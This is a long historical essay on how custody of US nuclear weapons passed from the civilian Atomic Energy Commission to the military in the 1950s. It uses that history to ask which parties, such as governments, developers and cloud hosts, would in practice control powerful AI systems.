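# Legal authority and physical possession: what nuclear custody in the 1950s suggests about who would control powerful AI

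## What it means to control a weapon or an AI system

Control over a powerful technology can rest with several people at once. One person may have legal authority, meaning the recognised right to decide whether and how to use it, while others guard it, maintain it and know how it works. The United States divided control of its nuclear weapons in this way after the Second World War. The president claimed the sole right to order their use. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made the bombs and from 1947 held them, and the armed forces had the aircraft to drop them. By the end of the 1950s most of the bombs had passed to the armed forces, but the president's right to decide had not changed on paper.

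Advanced AI systems raise a similar problem. A government may claim a say over how people use a system, one company may have built it, and another may own the computers it runs on. The nuclear record is useful because possession of the weapons changed hands within little more than a decade while the formal rule stayed roughly constant, which comes close to a test of what possession alone gives people.

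### Four powers

Ordinary speech has one word, "control", for at least four powers:

1. The right to order use, which is legal authority in the sense just given.
2. Physical possession, or having the thing within reach, whatever the rules about using it.
3. The technical means to make it work: the parts, codes, equipment and skilled people without which the thing is inert.
4. The ability to stop it, whether by holding back a part, cutting the power or refusing to carry out an order.

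Someone has de facto control if they can determine in practice what happens, whether or not they have the legal right to. This control usually comes from some mixture of possession, technical means and the ability to stop things.

Custody is an assigned responsibility for holding and guarding something, and officials can transfer it with a signature. On 13 July 1945, three days before the first nuclear test, Brigadier General Thomas Farrell signed a receipt for the test bomb's plutonium and gave the receipt to Louis Slotin, the physicist in charge of the nuclear assembly. This formally transferred the plutonium from the Los Alamos scientists to the Army, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978). The Army now had custody of the plutonium while a civilian scientist was preparing it for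 use.

The same history describes a case from January 1969 in which control of the nuclear missiles at a single site was divided among several parties. National Guard units, which belong to the individual states, manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, and some of them had Nike Hercules missiles with nuclear warheads. The Guard crews ran the missiles under operational orders from the North American Air Defense Command. But guardsmen were not employees of the Defense Department, so the department could not give them custody of the warheads. A separate federal detachment at each site controlled access to the warhead's arming plug and could stop a nuclear launch by withholding it. Only the president could authorise a nuclear launch.

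### A law about custody

After the war, Congress spent nearly a year deciding who should run atomic energy. It rejected a bill, drafted with the Army's help, that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian members whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Section 9 required the president to transfer all atomic weapons and their parts to the AEC. The AEC could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. Under section 6, he could also direct it to hand weapons over to the military "for such use as he deems necessary" to defend the country.

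That phrase is the closest Congress came to addressing the use of the weapons. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from the research website President and the Bomb, interprets the clause as concerning only who has physical access to the weapons, and the wording supports that reading. The clause lets the president order deliveries based on his view of what the country needs. If he had sent fifty bombs to an air base, nothing in section 6 would have determined who could then order a crew to drop one.

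Officials in the late 1940s knew that nobody had settled who could order the use of atomic weapons. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an essay on the website President and the Bomb, collects the evidence. In early 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg was planning the force that became Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that would have delivered most of the weapons. He wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the times and targets of atomic attacks. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked for a formal study. As he saw it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might use the bomb on their own initiative, or the government might reserve the decision for the president or some other official. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it. President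 Harry Truman's August 1945 order against dropping more atomic bombs on Japan without his express authority applied only to that war.

A September 1948 report by the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The staff declined to recommend any decision on whether or when the United States would use the weapons. They thought it unwise to prescribe in advance for a war nobody could foresee, and they feared that the slightest sign of reluctance might tempt the Soviet Union into aggression. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, an account of Truman and the bomb, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls the report, known as NSC-30, the first official document to establish the president's sole authority, and says Truman tacitly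 approved it that same month (Wellerstein 2025). Because NSC-30 was executive policy, a later president could have replaced it without asking Congress.

Two years later, at a press conference on 30 November 1950 during the Korean War, Truman told reporters that the military commander in the field would have charge of the use of the weapons. This alarmed people, and later that day his staff issued a correction saying that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb" (Truman Library, 1950). No such law existed, as the essay at President and the Bomb points out. Congress had legislated on custody and production, but the rule about use came from NSC-30.

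According to a 1950 wire report in Papers Past's *Truman's Statement Clarified*, a White House spokesman explained that only the president could decide to use the bombs and that they were, under the law, in the custody of the AEC. He seems to have been thinking of the 1946 Act rather than the Constitution, and to have treated a rule about who kept the bombs as if it were a rule about who could use them. William Lanouette, writing in Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, instead derives the president's authority over nuclear use from his constitutional role as commander-in-chief, and holds that nobody has ever disputed it. The constitutional argument has some merit, because a commander-in-chief can forbid his officers to use a weapon without a statute. But the claim that nobody disputed his authority is hard to reconcile with Royall's memorandum, in which the civilian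 head of the Army treated the matter as open.

The mistake was easy to make because the two rules had nearly the same effect for the first few years. The AEC held the bombs, and the armed forces had the aircraft to drop them. Only the president could order the bombs delivered to the military, so he had de facto control of nuclear use well before anyone wrote down that he had the authority. Physical separation accounted for much of the control that people later credited to law, though probably not all of it. Vandenberg, for one, expected his orders to come from Washington, and nothing in Royall's memorandum suggests that the generals meant to go around the president. Still, nobody had tested whether that expectation would hold with the bombs in military hands.

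### Why Truman refused the military in 1948

The armed forces had wanted the bombs back since losing them. In November 1947 the Military Liaison Committee, through which the services dealt with the AEC, asked for custody of completed weapons, arguing that the services had to be ready to use them at any time. The technical side of the dispute came to a head the following May at Los Alamos and nearby Sandia Base, where AEC and military staff worked side by side. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that the weapons were complex, needed constant inspection and testing, and should stay with people who could recognise faults and improve the design. General Kenneth Nichols, speaking for the services, replied that men who had never handled, assembled or repaired a bomb could not rely on it in battle.

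Bradbury and Nichols were both arguing about technical means, and both assumed that people become skilled with bombs by handling them. Bradbury therefore wanted to leave the bombs with the people who already had the skill, while Nichols wanted his men to have the bombs so that they could acquire it.

On 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked the White House to transfer the entire stockpile to the military. According to Wellerstein, he argued that divided responsibility invited confusion and delay in a surprise attack, that crews needed to be familiar with the weapon, that the services could disperse the bombs to places from which they could deliver them quickly, and that military experience would improve later designs. In Forrestal's view, the government could hand over the weapons without changing who decided on their use.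 When he argued for dispersal, he referred to delivering the bombs "when and if such use is approved by the President".

David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the technical points mattered less than the principle of civilian control, and that the president was the person to judge it. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman then told the group that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". He said it was used to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. He ended the meeting by saying that this was no time to be juggling an atom bomb around. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had turned the request down.

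Lilienthal was a party to the dispute and won it, so his diary may be somewhat less reliable. A second record of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), does not mention women and children, but it includes Truman's main point, that responsibility for using the bomb was his and he proposed to keep it. Lanouette quotes Truman worrying that same year about "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Publicly, in a statement of 24 July that the Truman Library (1948) reproduces, Truman based his decision on the principle that a free society places civil authority above military power.

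Together, these give a fairly clear reason why Truman refused to hand over custody of the bombs. He did not trust a rule about their use to hold once the people it bound had them in their depots. Nobody in the room had challenged his right to decide, but he refused anyway to protect that right.

### The removable core

The design of the early bombs gave the AEC firmer control than guarding a warehouse would have. An implosion bomb uses high explosive to squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction runs through it. In the first designs that core, or nuclear capsule, was a separate piece, and without it only the bomb's ordinary explosive could go off. Crawford (2023), in a newsletter on the history of technology, reports that the AEC stored each core apart from its bomb in a canister called a birdcage, built to prevent an accidental chain reaction. The three original storage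 sites, in New Mexico, Texas and Kentucky, had special vaults for the cores, which only a few AEC staff could unlock.

Inserting the core into one of the first bombs took time and skill. Wellerstein explains on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that a crew had to remove a layer of high explosive, open the metal shell beneath it, lower in a plug containing the core, replace everything, and connect the detonators. Designs that let a crew insert the core in flight came some years later.

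So the military could possess a bomb without the means to produce a nuclear explosion. Its leaders resented this. In Lilienthal's notes of the July meeting, National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), one of the military party complains that the AEC let their men take out bombs only "without the hot stuff". The arrangement could last only as long as designers kept building bombs with removable cores.

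### The same powers over an AI model

The closest equivalent to the core in an AI system is the file containing the model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They start from arbitrary values, pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialised chips, and gradually adjust the values to improve the outputs. Further training shapes how the model behaves, including its trained restrictions, which are the requests it will refuse and the limits it will keep to. Running the finished model takes far less computing power than training it, though a large one still needs a cluster of expensive chips and the software to drive them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because weights are data, a second party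 can acquire a complete copy while the first keeps the original, which was never possible with a plutonium core.

Most users of an AI model do not possess its weights. They send requests over the internet to a model in a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents out computers. Under this arrangement, called cloud hosting, the people who manage the service can cut the customer off. They can also change the model's behaviour without the customer's involvement, by replacing the weights or by changing the standing instructions that accompany each request or the filters that screen the answers. If a customer runs a private copy, the developer can no longer change that copy without the customer's cooperation. The legal right to decide what the model may do might belong to any of these parties, or to a government that has neither the weights nor the chips.

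In each of these arrangements somebody runs the system day to day, and the question is whether such operators inevitably come to control it. Forrestal's request assumed that they need not, and Truman's refusal makes sense only if he thought they might. It is easy to show that operators gain some influence, since the services themselves cited familiarity with the weapon as a reason for having it. Showing that control is inevitable is harder, because the influence would have to grow into control even where somebody else keeps an essential part or can shut the system off.

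## How the weapons passed from civilian to military hands

Truman and his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, transferred the stockpile to the military in stages over about ten years, starting with bombs that had no cores, rather than granting Forrestal's 1948 request all at once. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds that the change came through a long series of small steps, with no single decision or announced shift of policy behind it.

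By 1950 soldiers were doing most of the work of civilian custody. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) counts eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, including two bomb-assembly teams of 77 men each and about 200 guards. The military staff inspected and maintained the bombs under AEC supervision, because the AEC had too few people to do this itself and no plan for finding more. Bradbury's 1948 argument that soldiers lacked the skill to look after the bombs no longer held.

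### From empty bombs to complete ones, 1950 to 1953

In March 1950 the AEC itself proposed the first step, offering the military its stock of non-nuclear assemblies, which were bombs without their capsules (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*). On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 of them so that crews could practise.

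The Korean War began eleven days later, and the Joint Chiefs asked to store more assemblies at bomber bases in England. They wanted the assemblies there in advance because these made up most of a bomb's bulk and transport aircraft were scarce. In a crisis, only the capsules would then have to cross the Atlantic. The chairman of the Military Liaison Committee persuaded the AEC's commissioners to back the request, and Truman approved it. By the end of July there were 89 assemblies in Britain, and more soon went to Guam and to aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the capsules in the United States.

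Truman treated these moves as preparations that carried no authority to use the bombs. In a letter of 25 August 1950, he told the secretary of defense that any further such moves must first go to a committee of the State Department, the Defense Department and the AEC.

Truman seems to have ignored his own rule the following spring. The Joint Chiefs asked him for a small number of complete weapons, and Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as the AEC's chairman, somehow found out and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to transfer the weapons by the time he met Dean on 6 April 1951. Nine went to an Air Force unit on Guam in late June. Truman assigned them to General Vandenberg, by then the Air Force chief of staff, as his personal representative. Dean left the meeting with the impression that Truman would consult the AEC and the State Department before using them. But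 an AEC paper of 1961, which a White House aide forwarded (Belk, in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*), quotes him describing the transfer as the end of the commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve.

By this point the AEC was defending its position only weakly. In March 1951, Wainstein and colleagues report, its chairman told the Military Liaison Committee that AEC custody was an empty concept because the military already did so much of the work. The next month the AEC and the committee jointly proposed giving the services enough capsules to match all the assemblies they held. The Joint Chiefs rejected the proposal as untimely, without explanation. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that the services took whatever they could get.

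In December 1951 the Joint Chiefs complained again about divided responsibility. The result was *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (Lay, 1952), a short policy document that Truman approved on 10 September 1952 and that the National Security Council's executive secretary circulated the same day. Under its first provision, if the president decided to use atomic weapons, he would authorise the secretary of defense to use them under whatever conditions he specified. The second provision gave the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. This custody was expressly subject to the first provision. The AEC kept the remaining weapons and a right of access to those in military custody.

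The Agreed Concepts put in writing that holding a weapon gave the military no right to use it. According to the commentary on Lay's memorandum at President and the Bomb, the AEC had objected strongly to a vaguer draft and to comments by the Joint Chiefs that it thought left the military too much latitude over use. But the Agreed Concepts set no limit on how many weapons "readiness" might require, so nearly all the later transfers could go ahead under them.

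A Defense Department study that autumn proposed moving the entire stockpile to military custody. The department dropped the idea as inadvisable after the secretary of defense consulted the State Department and the AEC.

The capsules followed under Eisenhower. The Joint Chiefs recommended sending them abroad in May 1953, the State Department and the AEC agreed, and Eisenhower approved on 20 June. His two main conditions were that no site could have more capsules than assemblies, and that capsules could go only where the United States did not need another government's consent, which in practice meant Guam and the carriers. The AEC paper that Belk forwarded gives the reason for the move: the assemblies would be useless unless capsules were readily available. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs had argued for sending assemblies abroad because the capsules could follow by fast aircraft, but by 1953 the presence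 of the assemblies abroad had become the reason for sending the capsules too.

### Civilian custodians on military bases

In December 1954 Eisenhower approved a plan to store weapons at bases inside the United States as well, close to the aircraft that would carry them. Together with the overseas deployments, this would have put about half the stockpile in military custody. Lewis Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, proposed that the AEC keep custody of the weapons at the bases, but his own commission sided with the secretary of defense.

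The commission did object to handing over hydrogen bombs, and this time it won a concession. In August 1955 Eisenhower ruled that the AEC would keep custody of all weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, even those stored on military bases.

The AEC therefore sent a small detachment of civilian custodians to each of these bases. Under procedures the two agencies agreed to in September 1955, the custodians kept the capsules in AEC-controlled buildings or compartments, and nobody could insert one into a high-yield weapon unless the custodian approved and was present. But the procedures let base personnel handle the other nuclear components for maintenance and let crews load them into aircraft in an emergency. Neither counted as a transfer of custody. The custodians also depended largely on the Defense Department's communications to reach their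 own agency.

The Pentagon soon wanted to remove the civilians. In April 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson wrote to Strauss that a crew had to install the capsule in the bomb's insertion mechanism before loading the bomb into an aircraft, so bombers sent away on warning of an attack would leave with incomplete weapons and have to land again before they could strike. He added that a civilian on board a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. He proposed that military commanders act as the AEC's agents instead, since they would obey its restrictions as readily as civilians did.

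In June 1956, the AEC conceded that military officers could act as its designated representatives and hold weapons for it on ships, aircraft and vehicles. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, the agencies extended the arrangement to all weapons above 600 kilotons that were dispersed, or stored with or near the forces that would use them. The AEC now had custody of these hydrogen bombs through the officers it had designated, while the military had sole physical possession.

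### The emergency transfer agreement of 1956

Most of the stockpile was still in AEC depots in 1956, and the Pentagon worried about how fast it could get the weapons out. In 1953 the AEC had estimated that a presidential order would take twelve minutes to reach a storage site. The Pentagon replied that this assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays.

In a letter of 23 March 1956 that the AEC's chairman also signed, the Department of Defense (1956) asked Eisenhower to make the transfer automatic in an emergency. He agreed on 4 April. The Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Transfer of Atomic Weapons* (1956), signed on 4 May, sets out the procedure:

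1. A senior commander declares a "Defense Emergency". Seven commanders had this power, among them the head of Strategic Air Command, and so did anyone above them. The commander had to confirm either a major attack by the Soviet Union, China or their allies on American forces overseas or on allied forces, or an overt attack of any kind on the United States.
2. Word of the declaration reaches the storage site with an authenticating code word. The AEC and the Defense Department chose the word jointly. The AEC gave it to its custodians, and the department gave it to the authorised commanders and a few of their staff.
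3. The local military commander, or someone he has designated, writes the name of the declaring commander and the code word on a printed certificate, signs it and gives it to the AEC custodian.
4. The custodian immediately releases every finished weapon he holds, and custody passes to the Defense Department at that moment.
5. The president and the AEC's chairman receive a report that the transfer has begun. The weapons go back once the commanders, or someone above them, decide that the emergency is over.

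The procedure for air defence was shorter. The head of Continental Air Defense Command could start the transfer by declaring a state of air-defence readiness or by issuing a yellow or red warning, even if no attack had taken place. The custodian then needed only a signed certificate, because the Pentagon thought a code word would slow the transfer.

Eisenhower had approved these transfers in advance, so nobody had to reach him before the military took custody. At the end of June 1956, the AEC still had custody of 2,262 of the country's 3,620 weapons, and one commander's declaration could transfer most of them to the military.

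The Department of Defense told Eisenhower that transfer was a preparatory step that "does not in any way imply authority to use the weapons". This was correct as a statement about legal authority, and it matched the Agreed Concepts. Forrestal had said much the same in 1948 without persuading Truman. But the argument leaves out the civilian custodian's ability to withhold the weapons. He worked in the depot, outside the military chain of command, and lost that ability once he accepted the certificate.

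A revised agreement took effect in March 1960. Release was no longer automatic, and only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority could order it. This took a power away from the field commanders, but they already had most of the weapons.

### The last transfers and the totals

In 1958 the Pentagon asked for custody of the dispersed hydrogen bombs as well, and the AEC agreed. Eisenhower approved the change in January 1959, and on 26 February he ordered the AEC to turn over dispersed weapons regardless of yield. The AEC kept a reserve in the main storage sites for the Joint Chiefs to allocate. Eisenhower's directives for the 1960 and 1961 fiscal years then reduced the AEC's share to under 10 percent of the stockpile, according to the paper that Belk forwarded.

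Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons in civilian and military hands from 1947 to 1959. The percentages below are calculated from their figures. From 1951 on, their totals match the fiscal-year-end totals in the Pentagon's custody history, so each row probably shows the holdings on 30 June.

| Year | AEC | Defense Department | Total | Military share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 298 | 0% |
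| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 438 | 2% |
| 1952 | 823 | 9 | 832 | 1% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1,161 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 1,630 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 2,280 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 3,620 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 12,305 | 68% |

The table evidently leaves out assemblies without capsules, so it does not show the transfers of 1950. It also overstates the AEC's hold on the weapons in the later years, because from 1957 military officers were looking after the dispersed hydrogen bombs listed in the AEC column.

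The AEC's holding more than tripled between 1953 and 1959. The military's holding overtook it because the stockpile grew tenfold and about three quarters of the increase went to the services. So for most of the decade the president was mainly deciding where new weapons should go, and those were probably easier to concede to the military than the ones the AEC already held.

### Why the AEC lost custody

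Wellerstein offers three connected explanations: the Soviet threat grew, the commission fought less hard over time, and the weapons changed.

The Soviet threat explains the timing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1953 it had a stockpile and aircraft to deliver it. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's case for custody in 1953 repeated the one Forrestal had made in 1948. The danger of a surprise nuclear attack, theoretical then, was now real, so the arguments Truman had rejected were more persuasive.

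But the need for speed is mainly a reason to keep bombs near the bombers, and it does not settle who should guard them there. In 1954 Strauss proposed putting the weapons on the bases under civilian custody, and Eisenhower tried roughly that with the hydrogen bombs. The Pentagon reported that this slowed the units' response. Wilson's example of the evacuated bombers is specific enough to be convincing, though the Pentagon was assessing an arrangement it had wanted to end from the start.

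There is good evidence that the commission stopped resisting. It offered the assemblies in 1950 and the capsules in 1951, and it rejected its own chairman's plan in 1954. When it did oppose a transfer, in 1955, Eisenhower let it keep formal custody of the largest weapons for more than three years, which suggests that it might have kept more if it had resisted more firmly. The AEC wrote in a 1961 paper that its concerted effort to invoke civilian control ended in the spring of 1956. Belk considered the paper a rather poor argument for leaving custody with the AEC. The admission is probably reliable, because it did not help that argument.

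Wellerstein suggests that later commissioners either thought the issue mattered less or trusted the military more. The staffing at Site Baker suggests another reason. The AEC would have needed hundreds of its own guards and technicians at every site to make its custody real, but it had eleven people at Site Baker. The services were running the stockpile day to day before they had custody of any of it, and Dean's remark about an empty concept shows that this weakened the AEC's will to keep custody. Even so, each transfer needed a president's approval, and the services did not take custody of the whole stockpile in 1952 when they could not get agreement.

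Wainstein and colleagues call the separate capsule the key to how the dispute ended, because it let the government settle the matter in stages. Truman could give the military most of a bomb while keeping the capsule, the essential part, in civilian hands. This protected civilian control in 1950, but it also made the first concession look harmless.

Later designs removed this option. In a sealed-pit weapon the core is built in, so whoever holds the weapon holds all of it. Sealed pits can help explain the transfers of 1959 and after, but not most of the earlier ones. The Joint Chiefs' storage rules show that some weapons had built-in cores by 1955, but Wilson's letter shows that the then-current high-yield bombs still used separate capsules in April 1956. By that summer the military had 38 percent of the stockpile, the emergency agreement was in place, and the AEC had begun to replace its civilian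 custodians with officers.

Wellerstein goes further and argues that the designs were partly a result of the shift. He says the government could have had weapons designed to suit civilian custody if that had been the main concern. He cites no document in which anyone chose a sealed pit in order to end the AEC's role, and there may not be one, but the circumstantial case is fairly good. Under the Agreed Concepts, the Defense Department stated the characteristics it wanted in a weapon and the AEC proposed how many to make. The delays that Wilson complained of in 1956 came from having to install a capsule, and a built-in core avoids them. The 1959 storage plan lists sealed-pit weapons for air defence and for use against submarines, where crews might have very little warning.

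American practice with allied forces is a better test, because the United States did want to keep control of weapons that other countries' crews would fire. Around 1960, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), American custodians in Europe kept the capsule of an older weapon until they had an authenticated order to use the weapon. With a sealed-pit weapon, they kept the arming plug, without which it could not detonate. A plug is perhaps a weaker safeguard, since a good technician might be able to make another, whereas no air base could make the plutonium for a capsule. Still, custodians could clearly hold back an essential part of a sealed-pit weapon.

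Holding back a vital part was impractical for some weapons. The Defense Department said that removing one from the Thor and Jupiter missiles would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe, so control at the last moment depended on an American custodian at the launch controls and on the agreement with the host government. How much could be held back depended largely on how much delay the US government would accept. With allied forces, the department's rule was to hold back at least one essential part wherever this did not seriously compromise readiness. The AEC could have asked for arming plugs on the same terms in 1959, but it had already agreed to give up the weapons.

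## What possession gave the commanders

By 1959 the armed forces held about two thirds of the nuclear stockpile, but the rule that only the president could order its use still stood. Possession could have weakened that rule by enabling commanders to use the weapons without orders, by giving them the main say over how a president could use them, or by leading presidents to give them permission to decide for themselves. All three happened to some extent, but the evidence is uneven, and possession does not fully explain them.

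### General LeMay and the man with the key

Even before the transfers, the military could have gained access to the bombs more easily than the law suggested, because its own soldiers guarded them. Wellerstein remarks that, even under civilian custody, the military might have been able to "run amok" with the weapons. A civilian custodian with a key could hardly have held off the guards, so his refusal to hand over the bombs would have worked only if the guards and their officers chose to respect it.

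General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command (SAC) from October 1948 to 1957, said in June 1984 that he had made his own arrangement with one of these civilians. He was speaking in a group interview with three other retired generals, which Kohn and Harahan published as *Strategic Air Warfare* (1988). "Our troops guarded them, but we didn't own them", he said of the bombs, and this worried him. So he sent someone, possibly his director of operations, General John Montgomery, to talk to "the guy who had the key". LeMay had decided that he would take the bombs under certain conditions, for instance if he woke one morning and Washington was gone. He "got no static from this man". He said that they had an understanding but that he never had to take the bombs.

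General Leon Johnson, who had commanded SAC's bombers in England, was uneasy with this and asked whether LeMay was saying that he could have started the war. LeMay replied that he absolutely was not, but that if the president was out of action, he would at least have got the bombs to his units and loaded them. Johnson pointed out that LeMay could not have released them. LeMay said he would have under certain circumstances, and described being on his own with half the country destroyed and no orders coming. Johnson said he would want at least that much destruction before LeMay considered it, and LeMay answered that he might not have waited that long.

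LeMay then qualified this, saying he had in mind a country already under attack and a commander who had no orders and expected none soon. He doubted that he would have retaliated if only Washington had been hit, and he saw no point in discussing the exact conditions. His main point was that agreements to get the weapons gave SAC some options when it would otherwise have had none.

The understanding with the custodian, if it existed, could have given LeMay only the bombs. He seems to have been prepared to decide on his own to drop them.

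The story is weak evidence. LeMay was recalling events from about 35 years earlier, and he could not name the custodian or say for certain whom he had sent. General Jack Catton, who had served on his staff, agreed to a date of 1948 or 1949, but only after Kohn suggested it. Kohn and Harahan cite no document that supports the story, and they describe the interview as the collective memory of four airmen, not as history. The story also suited LeMay's reputation as a man who got things done.

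On the other hand, LeMay was admitting in front of colleagues that he had planned to go around the law. Each general read and approved the edited transcript before publication, and LeMay left the story in, so he probably did send someone. The custodian's agreement is much less certain, because "no static" is only a second-hand report that he did not object, and many people would avoid arguing with a general's emissary about a hypothetical catastrophe.

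LeMay could not have acted quickly in those years anyway. Montgomery said in another interview that even with a presidential order, SAC's original atomic unit would have needed five or six days to leave its base in New Mexico, collect bombs from an AEC site and fly to a forward base before it could attack. But Catton recalled that during the Korean War, SAC could have delivered atomic weapons in the Far East within about sixteen hours, if the president had decided to use them. Later SAC kept bombers loaded on the ground, and eventually in the air, so they could respond within the warning time.

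Catton also insisted that the procedures for launching an attack had become "absolutely inviolable" and that nobody could attack with atomic weapons without the proper authority. Kohn asked whether LeMay had been describing a time before those procedures existed, and LeMay agreed. Kohn and Harahan date SAC's "positive control" procedures to the mid-1950s. Under these procedures, bombers could take off on warning but needed a further order to attack. SAC added electronic locks only in the 1960s.

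So for some years the main thing that stopped a bomber crew from using a complete weapon was a set of rules the crew had learned to follow. Catton may well have been right to trust these rules, but they were inviolable only as long as crews followed them. The possibility that a crew might break them was serious enough for Fred Iklé of RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, to study it. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists his October 1958 report on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation.

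Johnson had looked into the same problem in Italy, where he asked an Italian colonel at a Jupiter missile site whether a deranged colonel could fire the missile. The colonel replied indignantly that his family went back to the year 1200 and nobody in it had ever been deranged, but he did not say whether the missile could be fired that way.

The rules limited LeMay too. To use a weapon without authority, he would have needed bomber crews to obey him instead of the procedure. Possession was spread across a great many people in the military, most of whom had been trained to expect an order from above.

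### Who wrote the war plan

The evidence for SAC's influence over war plans is stronger. On his first morning at headquarters in 1948, LeMay asked to review the war plan, but there was none. Catton recalled that officers in the bomber units had assumed someone higher up had prepared one.

In January 1949 LeMay sent every SAC aircraft that could fly on a simulated attack against Dayton, Ohio. Not one completed the mission as briefed, and the simulated bombs fell between 5,000 and 10,000 feet from their targets. He then had Montgomery write a plan that assigned specific targets to each crew and aircraft. Kohn and Harahan say this became the basis for all of SAC's training, the structure of its forces and, to some degree, the forces it later requested.

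When Kohn asked the generals whether SAC's plan in the 1950s had come from Washington, LeMay replied, "It was ours". He said that SAC had written the plan until he left in 1957, with perhaps a little guidance on targets from Washington. Catton said that planning was centred at SAC and "no place else" because "the expertise was there", and that both the Air Force staff in Washington and the Joint Chiefs recognised this.

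The way SAC worked reinforced its advantage. It answered directly to the Joint Chiefs, so no regional commander could redirect its bombers to his own battles. LeMay brought officers from the bomber wings to headquarters to help write the plan. Each wing commander then had to brief his superior in person whenever his wing's orders changed. An official in Washington who questioned the plan would have been arguing with people who knew every target and route in it.

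Both men were proud of the organisation they were describing, and Washington may have given more guidance on targets than LeMay acknowledged. But Johnson didn't dispute LeMay's account, although he had been quick to object to the story about the key.

A president who decides to fight a nuclear war needs a plan for it, and he cannot write one quickly. If SAC had the only detailed plan, he could approve it or refuse it, but he would have had trouble ordering anything very different at short notice. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that Eisenhower wanted to keep a clash overseas from turning automatically into an all-out war, but that the first national nuclear war plan, which dates from 1960, assumed massive use of nuclear weapons in the opening attack. By then SAC was no longer planning alone. Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012) describes a joint planning staff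 that combined the targeting of the Air Force, the Navy and the allies.

SAC wrote the plan because it had the aircraft and the crews who would have to carry it out. Possession of the bombs cannot have been the source of this influence, because SAC had its plan in 1949 and the armed forces did not receive their first complete weapons until 1951. According to Meilinger, the AEC was so secretive in the early years that the Air Force knew little about how many bombs would be available for its main mission.

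The transfers made the plan faster to execute and ended SAC's dependence on AEC depots. But SAC would probably have dominated nuclear planning even if civilians had kept every capsule, because by the late 1950s it had nearly 224,000 airmen, about 2,000 bombers and a third of the Air Force's budget.

### Permission in advance

Eisenhower gave commanders advance legal permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances without asking him. This is usually called predelegation. The reason was close to LeMay's. A Soviet attack on Washington might kill the president and everyone entitled to act for him, leaving the surviving forces with nobody to give them a lawful order.

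Eisenhower began with air defence. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that on 18 April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against air attack on the United States and its coastal air defence zones. He had agreed to the automatic emergency transfers two weeks earlier, so he granted custody and permission to use the weapons in separate decisions.

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a wider authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons. It also covered responses to attacks by sea on the United States and to attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on American forces abroad, as well as retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. State Department officials had come to accept the last of these. A week earlier, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept predelegation to SAC's commander in case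 a nuclear attack cut off the president.

The new authorisation would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This took more than two years, largely because Eisenhower and his advisers kept finding wording that a commander could read too broadly. Burr (2001) reports that Eisenhower said at a meeting in June 1958 that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation.

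That September, Lay reviewed a revised draft and raised several problems. The draft cited a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port as an example of an attack. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if the attacker came from a Middle Eastern country. It also let commanders strike attacking forces inside Soviet bloc territory, and Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons, such "defence" might amount to retaliation.

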